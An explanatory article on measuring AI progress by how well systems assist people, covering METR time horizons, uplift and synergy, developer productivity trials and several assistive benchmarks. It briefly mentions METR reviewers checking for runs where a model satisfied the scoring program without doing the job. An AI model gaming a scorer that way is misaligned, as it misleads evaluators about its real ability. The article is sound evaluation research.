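# Measuring AI progress by how well systems assist people instead of how well they work alone

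## What benchmarks reward today and what an assistive measure would change

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers use benchmarks to compare models with each other, with earlier models and with people. In most benchmarks, the model works without human help and is scored on its output. Several groups of economists and computer scientists now propose scoring what a person achieves with the system, how much effort the person spends checking it, and how the system behaves when it is likely to be wrong. These measures would either supplement the existing score or take priority over it.

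The usual score is *unattended completion*, the share of tasks a system finishes acceptably with no human help during the task. It suits an *autonomous system*, which works through a task alone and whose output takes effect without a human decision. The value of an *assistive system* comes through a person who directs, checks or decides. These terms describe how a model is used more than the model itself, and the same model can be used in both ways.

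In an invented example, a tester gives a cautious model a year of bank statements from each of 20 small sports clubs and asks it to prepare their annual accounts. In eight of the clubs, the records don't explain one payment, say £300 from a J. Smith, which could be a membership fee or the repayment of a loan. The model gets the twelve clear cases right and in the other eight asks what the payment was for. In an unattended test nobody answers, those eight count as failures, and the model scores 60%. If each club's treasurer is there to answer, which takes half a minute, the same model scores 100%.

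A different model, given the same records, always guesses instead of asking. Half its guesses are right, so it scores 80% unattended. With the treasurers present it still guesses, and it hands over 20 tidy sets of accounts, four of which are wrong. If the treasurers catch two of the four, the result is 90%. This model scores higher than the one that asks on the unattended test but lower on the assisted one, so a developer who looks only at unattended completion will ship it.

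### How a score becomes a target

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Tasks that a program can mark therefore work equally well as benchmarks and as training material. Even if a benchmark stays secret, a developer can produce thousands of similar tasks. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports faster progress on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Labs had explicitly targeted both areas, and answers in both are easy to check automatically. This is consistent with developers putting more effort into areas where checking is easy, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks drive development, since coding tools also sell well.

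Benchmark scores also serve as publicity. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople post and repost one chart of AI progress on X, often to suggest that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

The standard warning about this is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. A score on 500 coding problems is informative as long as skill at those problems goes together with skill at coding in general. If a developer trains hard on similar problems, the score can rise much faster than general coding skill.

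*Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites work on Goodhart's law, but its main concern is that even an accurate score draws effort towards what it covers and away from what it omits. If asking the treasurer a question adds nothing to the score, developers have little reason to train models to ask it, even if nobody games the benchmark. New, secret tasks can fix a score that no longer reflects the skill it is meant to measure, but a neglected skill needs a test that counts it. Once people cared about an assistive score, it would become a target too, and would tend to become less reliable in the same way.

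### The time horizon

The chart comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It shows the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, so a two-hour horizon indicates how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and has them attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 60, 90 and 150 minutes, the length is the cube root of 60 × 90 × 150, or about 93 minutes, and a fourth person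 who gave up wouldn't count. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

The model then makes six independent runs at each task, with software that lets it use tools. A program scores the runs, and reviewers look for cases where the model satisfied the scoring program without doing the job. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns task length into a probability of success. One way to write it is

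$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the probability is one half, whatever the value of *b*. With *h* at 120 minutes and *b* at 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. (The same curve gives horizons at 80%, here 30 minutes; a 99% horizon would take many more tasks to pin down.)

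The 50% success rate is an average over quite different tasks. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on around a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the chart with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts the doubling time in METR's original data for 2019 to 2025 at around seven months, which is a little over threefold growth in a year.

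The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than their level. In the January 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates, as Faisal notes. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon published as ten hours could then be between about 4 and 23 hours.

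Multiplying an AI system's time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

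None of this makes the horizon a bad measure of unattended completion, and it is probably the best-known one because its unit is so easy to grasp. But the tasks are self-contained and well specified, and METR itself calls them much "cleaner" than real economic work, which tends to involve other people and results that no program can score. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is a selection bias, because a benchmark that needs mechanical marking ends up full of cut-and-dried tasks. METR's November update partly addressed this by adding tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even that task scores what the model produces by itself, so the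 horizon doesn't measure how much better a METR researcher would design an evaluation with the model's help.

### The case for scoring people and systems together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose *centaur evaluations*, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together and the pair is what gets the score. The project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, borrows a production function from economics to describe the result:

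$$Y=f(K,L)$$

In *Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*), *K* is the computing budget, *L* is minutes of human time and *Y* is how well the task turns out. An ordinary benchmark reports *f*(*K*, 0), the result with no human time, but most people who use AI at work put some of their own time into the task, so *L* is above zero.

The case for moving off that edge mixes an economic reason with a safety reason, and they are worth pulling apart.

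The economic reason for an assistive measure is that technology that complements labour makes an hour of work produce more and tends to create new tasks and raise wages, while technology that substitutes for labour does the work instead and tends to lower pay for the skills it replaces. Kulveit and colleagues argue that because benchmarks steer research and the prevailing ones pit systems against people, research drifts towards substitutes without anyone having decided that it should. Haupt says more bluntly on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab page that "we self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily."

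Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, blame the drift partly on economic incentives and partly on the culture of computer science. They ask readers to imagine that open-source software had never existed and that coding models had learned to produce compiled programs directly, which computers can run but people can't readily read. Programmers could then only accept or reject the result. In fact, the models learned from public repositories that record every step of the work, and they write source code that programmers can read and change. Unger and Narayanan want the equivalent in law, medicine and other fields, through "white-box agents" that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that a person can intervene partway. A benchmark that scores only the final output doesn't reward systems for showing their work or letting people intervene.

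The economic argument has a gap, though. Suppose a bookkeeper with an AI system gets through three times as many accounts as before. Her employer might take on three times as many clients, or might dismiss two of every three bookkeepers. Her *uplift*, meaning her result with AI minus the result of the same kind of person without it, is identical in both cases. The outcome depends on how much more bookkeeping people will buy when it gets cheaper, and no benchmark measures that. So the argument must also assume that tools built for collaboration displace fewer people, on the whole, than tools built for replacement. This is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues support it with economic theory and do not test it.

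The safety reason would hold even if wages didn't matter. A person who decides before an output takes effect can catch a system's mistakes, but only if they can tell a good output from a bad one. A test that includes people can measure whether they can. Kulveit and colleagues suggest recording how often people accept or override the AI's suggestions, and how often they are right to. They also cite a 2021 finding by Bansal and others that maximizing a system's accuracy on its own can make the human–AI team perform worse, because people struggle to predict how a very complex model will behave.

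Team tests also matter for misuse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when evaluators ask whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon, they are already evaluating a person together with an AI, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. Whether higher uplift is good therefore depends on who the person is.

These two reasons can conflict. When a clerk approves the work of fifty AI agents, a human still takes part in the decisions, though perhaps too quickly to add much, and most of the jobs disappear. A courier who follows an app's every instruction has a job but decides almost nothing. Someone designing an assistive measure has to know which of these outcomes they want to prevent, because output per hour of human work doesn't measure whether the clerk reads what she approves, and counting correct overrides doesn't show how many clerks are left.

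### The case for standalone tests

People often want to be rid of a task. The treasurer is a volunteer and would probably be glad never to deal with the accounts again. Unger and Narayanan accept that automation is sometimes the better outcome, and that some of the opposition to it comes from narrow short-term self-interest. If a system can do the accounts correctly without asking anything, any time the treasurer spends on them is wasted, and a score that rewarded human involvement for its own sake would favour a system that left her work to do. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's approach largely avoids this problem because it counts human minutes as an input that a good system uses sparingly. But where the system alone already does as well as the pair, a standalone test would show the same thing as a team test with less effort.

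Unassisted performance is also worth measuring in its own right. A buyer who plans to leave a system running overnight needs to know what it can do alone, as does anyone worried about AI agents acting without permission. METR tends to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of autonomy-related risks, and its chart, which people share as evidence of coming job losses, is partly meant to help assess safety.

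Kulveit and colleagues agree that standalone evaluation should continue. They say it measures something different from team evaluation, and they object that the field often treats it as the only thing to measure. Their example is the self-driving car, which has to pass tests on its own even though it will share the road with human drivers and human operators will monitor the fleet. They propose using standalone benchmarks for quick screening, simulated people during design, and real participants mainly for systems close to release, because studies with people are slow and costly.

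A harder objection to answer is that a model which can do more alone will usually help more too. If that held nearly always, ranking models by the tasks they complete unattended would give the same order as ranking them by what people achieve with them, and the cheaper unattended test would be enough. The two models in the treasurer example change places only because the numbers were chosen to produce that result. Bansal and others showed that this can happen outside an invented example, but their result dates from 2021 and is weak evidence of how often the models of late 2026 would change places. Whether a new ranking would change what developers build is a separate question.

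## Measuring how much a person gains from working with AI

Testers need an experiment with human participants to settle whether the models that do the most alone also help people the most. Some people do a task with AI, others do it without, the AI does it by itself, and the tester compares the results. The design is simple, but the comparison can go wrong in several ways, and testers now also struggle to find people willing to work without AI.

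### How to run the comparison

The tester chooses the task and the outcome measure before anyone knows who will get the AI. The outcome can be the quality people reach in a fixed time or the time they need to reach a fixed quality. It shouldn't be a count of something AI can produce with little effort. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object to studies that counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program), because a developer with AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into several. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. This doesn't mean they get eight times as much work done, but Thomas Kwa argues in a METR research note that, under standard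 economic assumptions, it implies an uplift above twofold for individual researchers, which would still be a large gain.

The choice of outcome can decide the verdict. For Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), economists gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of access to the coding agent Claude Code. Over six months they started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but they submitted or posted no more papers. A tester who had settled on projects would report a gain and one who had settled on papers wouldn't. (Six months may just be too short for papers.)

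The next step is to compare three conditions: a person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI. All three need the same tasks, information, deadline and scoring, preferably with markers who don't know which condition produced the work. The AI working alone also needs a decent prompt and the tools it would normally have, since a careless set-up lowers its score and makes the pair look better by comparison.

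Some testers add the AI-alone condition later. In Project Fetch, a robotics experiment by Anthropic, teams of volunteers programmed a robot with and without Claude, and Claude later tried the same tasks alone. Both the volunteers and Claude failed the last task, getting the robot to fetch a beach ball autonomously, though a researcher with more robotics experience managed it. A task that everybody fails or everybody passes can't show a gain from AI, so it helps to try the tasks on a few people first.

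The tester then randomly assigns people to work with or without AI, so that existing differences between people aren't mistaken for the effect of AI. In Anthropic's social science study, researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents produced more research than those who hadn't, but they may have been more productive to begin with. The tester can also give each person several tasks and randomize which ones they do with AI, then compare each person's work with AI to their own work without it. Nobody should do the same task twice, because they would remember the solution.

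Some people who are offered AI don't use it, and some people in the control group use it anyway. Among Anthropic's social scientists, 34% of those with free access used AI for data cleaning, against 25% of the control group. The offer of free access changed whether people used AI for that task in only about nine cases in a hundred, so the effect of using the agent could be much larger than the effect of offering it. The tester should still compare the groups as assigned, because dropping the people who ignored the AI would bring back the self-selection that randomizing removed.

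Finally the tester computes uplift and synergy. With *Y*<sub>H</sub> for the average result of people alone, *Y*<sub>A</sub> for the AI alone and *Y*<sub>HA</sub> for people with AI,

$$\text{uplift}=Y_{HA}-Y_{H}$$

$$\text{synergy}=Y_{HA}-\max(Y_{H},\,Y_{A})$$

*Synergy* is the score of a person working with AI minus the higher of the scores that the person and the AI get separately. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Uplift is therefore 69 − 55 = 14 points, and synergy is 69 − 73 = −4 points. The AI helped these people, but they would have been right more often if they had copied its answers.

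The same experiment also had people classify pictures of birds, using the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. People alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%, so uplift and synergy were both 9 points. The two always coincide when the AI alone is no better than the person. When it is better, synergy is smaller by exactly the AI's lead:

$$\text{synergy}=\text{uplift}-\max(0,\,Y_{A}-Y_{H})$$

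The main reason to include the AI-alone condition is to find out whether people add anything to the AI's answers. If the hotel participants had copied every answer, their uplift would have been 18 points, the most anyone could gain from that AI without adding something themselves. A tester who measured only uplift would conclude that the AI had assisted them very well, even though they had contributed nothing.

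Estimates of synergy tend to be too low because the baseline is the higher of two noisy scores. Suppose people alone and the AI alone would each pass 70% of tasks in the long run, and a tester tries both on 50 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the higher of the two will average nearly 74%. A pair that also passes 70% will then seem to have a synergy of almost −4 points instead of 0. One remedy is to use half of the tasks to find out whether people or the AI are stronger, and the other half to compare the pair with the stronger one.

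### What hundreds of experiments found

The hotel review example is typical. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured all three conditions. They expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of 0.64 means a difference of 6.4 points.

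On average, people did better with AI than without it, with an uplift of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger, with a synergy of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Average synergy was +0.46 where people alone outperformed the AI and −0.54 where the AI alone outperformed people. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves or the AI. Unlike the bird-watchers, the hotel-review readers, who did barely better than chance, could not tell which suggestions to reject.

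If that is right, better models will tend to raise uplift and lower synergy. As a model overtakes people on more tasks, it can help them more, but they are less able to improve on its work. A developer who measures uplift will be able to report gains with each new model for some time, while one who measures synergy may see it fall even though nothing is wrong with the model.

Most of that evidence predates generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. Their October release covers 420 papers, with an average uplift of 0.53 and an average synergy of −0.35. Both intervals overlap with those from 2024, so the results show the same pattern and provide little evidence of a trend.

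Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update include a score for the AI alone, so the rest can't be used to tell whether the person added anything. The two averages therefore come from largely different sets of experiments, and subtracting one from the other would be a mistake.

Both analyses also contain hints about how to design collaboration between people and AI. In the 2024 analysis, synergy was −0.27 for tasks where people chose between fixed options and +0.19 for tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, though the second figure is based on 34 results and could easily be zero. In the 2026 update, having the person and the AI handle different parts of the work was associated with higher uplift and synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

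These averages may also understate how much collaboration helps. The 2024 analysis required separate scores for the person and the AI, so it left out tasks that neither could attempt without the other. Both analyses included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so they probably cover few of the newest models.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

Most of these experiments use tasks that the researchers made up. METR, whose time horizon measures what models do alone, ran the best-known trial of what AI adds to people's real work. For that trial, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

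Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. The 246 tasks averaged two hours each. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, though they could ignore AI if they thought it wouldn't help. The measured time included corrections made after another developer reviewed the change, so developers couldn't save time by submitting sloppy work.

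Because the outcome is a time, the trial expresses uplift as a percentage change:

$$\text{change in time}=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}}-1$$

The developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

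The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. It was measured with early-2025 tools, among people who knew their own large projects extremely well, and even then Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing from it. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumes that the effect varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, a repeat of the study could find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, even if AI had not improved.

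The gap between belief and measurement is more worrying for anyone designing such a test, because asking people is much easier than timing them. These developers were paid to consider the question, and on average they still got the direction of the effect wrong.

### When nobody wants to work without AI

METR started a follow-up trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Ten developers from the original trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) announced in February that the data were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and the keenest users did not take part.

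Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Another avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI saves 10% of the time on five of them and 80% on the other five, for an average saving of 45%. If she submits only the first five because she doesn't want to do the others without AI, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%. METR's raw estimates were an 18% saving for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown, and a 4% saving for the new ones, with an interval from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks these are probably lower bounds on the true savings.

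*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) offers some support for this. The saving was 6% over the whole sample but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before the coin flip, that AI would help substantially. If the tasks developers withheld resembled these, the true average would be higher. How much higher is unknown because the data exclude the tasks they most wanted AI for.

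METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept a ban on AI. Task times had become harder to measure, because some developers ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy. If an agent runs for an hour and the developer spends ten minutes instructing it and the rest on other work, it isn't obvious whether the task took ten minutes or sixty.

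METR listed several possible fixes. It could pay developers more and run shorter, more intensive experiments, or give everyone a fixed task so that nobody could withhold the interesting ones. It could also randomly assign each developer, instead of each task, to work with or without AI, but developers assigned to work entirely without AI would have even more reason to drop out.

Researchers can get around the refusals by giving everyone AI and randomizing which model each person gets. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants used one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model extra training). Each had eight hours of active human time, which counts the person's own work and so avoids the problem with the clock. People with Fable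 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{T}{t^{*}}=\frac{8}{4.4}\approx 1.8$$

Here *T* is the total time people had with the older model, and *t*\* is the time people with the newer model took to match what the first group had achieved by *T*.

The 1.8 measures the gain from one model over another, so it leaves out whatever Opus 4.6 already added to an unaided person. The pilot also used a single task, and a different one could give quite a different number. The ratio depends on the choice of *T* too. If people with Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after five hours, the remaining three would still count in the numerator, and 5 / 4.4, or about 1.1, would be a more accurate ratio. Testers who use this design should report the ratio at several values of *T*.

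Researchers who compare how well people work with an older and a newer model should also run each model on the same task alone. Otherwise they can't tell whether the newer model works better with people or is just better at the task. With those extra runs, they can properly test whether assisted and unassisted rankings agree by ranking several models both ways and counting how often they change places.

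*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, suggests keeping an unaided baseline but estimating it instead of measuring it. For example, an expert might estimate that a simple JavaScript interpreter would take 80 hours to build without AI, and the tester would then time people who build one with the newest model. Nobody has to build it unaided, but an error in the estimate distorts the result. If the correct figure was 50 hours, a person who finishes in one hour has an uplift of 50-fold, not 80-fold, and more careful timing would not reveal the mistake. METR's time horizons have the same weakness on the longest tasks.

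Measurements on fixed tasks also leave out how people change what they work on when they have AI. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. Suppose an analyst used to spend her 40-hour week writing ten reports, at four hours each. With AI, a report takes her two hours, and so does an interactive chart that would take 40 hours without it. She now makes ten of each per week. Her uplift on old tasks is a factor of 2, because each report takes half as long. Her uplift on new tasks is a factor of 11, because her new week's work would take 440 hours without AI. If a chart is worth 1.5 times as much to her clients as a report, her uplift in value is a factor of 2.5.

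All three numbers are correct, though a vendor will be tempted to quote the 11. The 2.5 is closest to what an employer cares about, but it depends on someone's judgment of what the charts are worth. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) asked about value and speed separately. Respondents put the change in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that figure, and the 2025 trial is also grounds for doubt.

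### Tasks that need both a person and an AI

If AI alone does better than people on many ordinary tasks, a tester can look for tasks where it doesn't. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) is a centaur evaluation for programming, with tasks meant to be too hard for a person or a model working alone. Each of its 45 task templates starts from a basic algorithm and adds complications that programmers meet at work, such as vague requirements, specifications given as diagrams, old code with almost no documentation, and rules specific to one business. To give people a reason to use the AI, the tasks also include tedious routine code and useful tools that most courses don't teach.

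They then screened the templates by testing a widely used commercial model on 20 tasks generated from each template, and each of several leading models on 10. They kept a template only if the first model passed at most one of its 20 tasks and each of the others passed at most one of its 10.

In the human study, 45 computer science students and recent graduates each did four tasks, two by hand and two with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in balanced order and with an hour for each task. They passed 18.89% of tasks by hand and 31.11% with Copilot. Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4 without a person passed 0.67%. In a fourth condition, a researcher helped the model past procedural failures but gave it no hints. This raised its pass rate to 2.89%, so some of the model's failures were not caused by poor reasoning.

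People passed 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 of 90 with AI help, a gain of 12.2 percentage points. Uplift and synergy both equal this gain because the AI alone scored far below the people. The gain was largest on the hardest third of the tasks, where passes rose from 2 of 30 to 7 of 30.

The 0.67% mostly reflects how Luo and colleagues selected tasks, since they admitted only those that models almost always fail. Such selection can reverse the sign of synergy. For example, if the AI alone passes 60 of 100 candidate tasks, people alone pass 40 and people with AI pass 58, uplift is +18 points and synergy is −2. Discarding the 60 tasks that the AI passes leaves 40. If people pass 12 of those alone and 16 with AI, the scores become 0% for the AI, 30% for people and 40% for people with AI. Synergy is now +10, although the people and the model are the same.

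The tedious code and the time limit favored people working with Copilot, but the screening didn't guarantee that they would do better than people without it, because the model could still have misled them often enough to cancel the benefit. In fact, people finished more tasks with the model's help, even though it almost never finished these tasks alone. An unattended benchmark with the same tasks would have rated the model as close to useless. We can't tell from this study whether such a benchmark would also have ranked several models wrongly, because Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model tested both alone and with people.

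The models date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs a person depends on the model. If a newer model passed 45% of the tasks alone and people using it passed 50%, uplift would grow from 12 points to 31, while synergy would shrink from 12 to 5.

The benchmark's owners could then keep the old tasks, but synergy would shrink as models learned to solve them without people. If they instead screened a new set against the newest models, the AI-alone score would return to nearly zero because the rules require it, and a reader comparing the two editions would think that models had made no progress. The owners could avoid both problems by keeping the old set for comparison over time and adding a random sample of ordinary programming tasks that nobody has screened against any model. This would also show how much of a programmer's work still needs both a person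 and an AI.

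## Testing assistance without recruiting people

Studies with people are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new version of a model. The cheaper options are to let another model play the person, to simulate whole conversations, or to study logs from people who already use the system. All three miss things that an experiment with people would catch.

### A weaker model in the person's place

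A *stand-in user* is a model or script that takes the person's place in a test of assistance. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) used one to rank several models twice, once by what they produce alone and once by how much they help.

The benchmark has seven tasks based on real work. In the assistance condition, the model under test writes guidance for a fixed, less capable "worker" model, which produces the deliverable. If the task were to write a pricing plan for a bakery, the model might advise the worker to calculate the cost of each loaf before looking at competitors' prices. In the automation condition, the model under test produces the deliverable itself. The worker also does each task without guidance, as a baseline. A panel of judge models compares the results in pairs, using a rubric for each task and without knowing which condition produced which result.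 The whole procedure runs ten times.

The models' ranking by how well they worked alone was only modestly correlated with their ranking as assistants. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did best alone was not the best assistant. On three tasks the unaided worker beat every assisted version, and only one model's guidance was better than no guidance on average.

This is evidence against using the unattended ranking as a substitute for an assisted one, but some of the disagreement may be noise. If most guidance makes little difference, the models' assistance scores will be close together and chance will decide much of their order. A tester can check this by running the whole test again and correlating each set of scores with its repeat. The standard correction is

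$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

where *r*<sub>xy</sub> is the correlation between assisting and automating, and *r*<sub>xx</sub> and *r*<sub>yy</sub> are the correlations of each score with its own repeat. With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.63, so the two abilities would go together more than the raw 0.4 suggests.

Having a weaker model follow an assistant's guidance is a good test of whether that guidance is clear and complete. If the assistant leaves out a step that only an expert would fill in, the weaker model will probably get stuck. The weaker model can also start the same task afresh with every assistant, while a person would remember the task from earlier attempts.

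But people differ from weaker models in more than ability. The sports club's treasurer may know less about accounting than the AI but be the only one who knows why J. Smith paid £300. A test in which the assistant writes guidance and the worker carries it out gives no credit for asking her. People also skim long advice, get tired and sometimes reject a suggestion because they know better. Kulveit and colleagues warn that current stand-ins probably underrepresent cognitive biases, fatigue, emotional states and the diversity of real users.

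Experiments with people are another reason for caution. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 update that people gained a lot from AI when the AI alone was better than they were at the task. CentaurBench's worker model is weaker than the assistants by design, yet most didn't help it. The worker may be worse than people at using advice, or people may benefit more because many experiments show them a suggested answer they can copy. Until somebody runs the same tasks with people, CentaurBench mainly shows that doing a task and advising a weaker model on it are different skills.

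### Simulated conversations

A stand-in can also hold a conversation, so testers can assess both the finished work and how the model treats its user. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a project led from the MIT Media Lab, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues simulate multi-turn conversations with users of different ages and backgrounds. A judge model then checks each transcript for a particular behaviour that the benchmark classes as desirable or undesirable. For example, when a student asks for help, the benchmark classes guiding her towards her own solution as desirable and doing the task for her as undesirable.

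ImpactBench has 809 of these metrics, drawn from 26 benchmarks. The team ran 48,540 conversations with ten models, or six per metric for each model. Models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. Both scores were lowest for learning and skill development, where models showed the desirable behaviours in 45.9% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in only 16.3%.

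Whether that is bad depends on what the user wants. A student who gets a finished essay has lost a chance to practise, but the treasurer may not want to become a better accountant. The overall ranking also changed when Archiwaranguprok and colleagues varied the age of the simulated users or the weights of the metrics. Someone choosing a model for a school should therefore look at the scores for learning and ignore the overall score.

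As a check on the judge model, human experts rated some of the same cases. The majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.667. Kappa subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.833-0.5}{1-0.5}\approx 0.667$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, which must have been about 50% to give this result. The agreement is decent, but it only concerns how the experts and the judge marked the same simulated conversations. They could agree every time even if no real student would write such messages, or if real students learned nothing from the behaviours that score well.

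Measuring what people learn from AI assistance requires human participants. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants played a game scored by how many of 64 discs they held at the end. The 111 players with AI help averaged 27.3 discs, against 21.5 for the 100 players without it. In later rounds, when nobody had help, the players who had previously had it were ahead by only 0.25 discs, with a confidence interval from −0.58 to 1.09. They still rated their own success higher than the other group did.

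Among the players who had help, those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (correlation of −0.31). The AI may have held them back, or weaker players may have relied on it more. A simulated learner couldn't settle this, because its later performance would depend on how well a model imitates the way beginners remember and forget. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing real participants on new problems, without AI, before and after the assisted session.

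### Usage logs

Developers already have logs of real people using their systems for real work. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides conversations into *automation*, in which the user delegates a task, and *augmentation*, in which the user and Claude work on it together. The augmentation share is the percentage of conversations classified as augmentation.

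The usage measures in Anthropic's January edition (2026) come from asking Claude set questions about anonymized transcripts. *Automation vs Augmentation*, a web page that collects data from the Index, classifies handing over a whole task with little input as automation, along with feedback loops, such as a user pasting in one error message after another until a program runs. It classifies revising work together, learning about a subject and having Claude check something as augmentation.

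Kulveit and colleagues give the share as 52%, up from 47% in 2025. The 52% comes from conversations in November 2025, and The Decoder reports that the share rose slightly in the following edition.

A change in the mix of tasks could raise the augmentation share from 47% to 52%, so the rise isn't evidence that Claude had become more collaborative. Suppose people use Claude only for drafting and translation, and that 80% of drafting conversations count as augmentation but only 30% of translation conversations do. If drafting makes up 34% of all conversations, the augmentation share is 47%. If drafting grows to 44%, the share rises to 52%, even though Claude and its users behave as before in both kinds of task.

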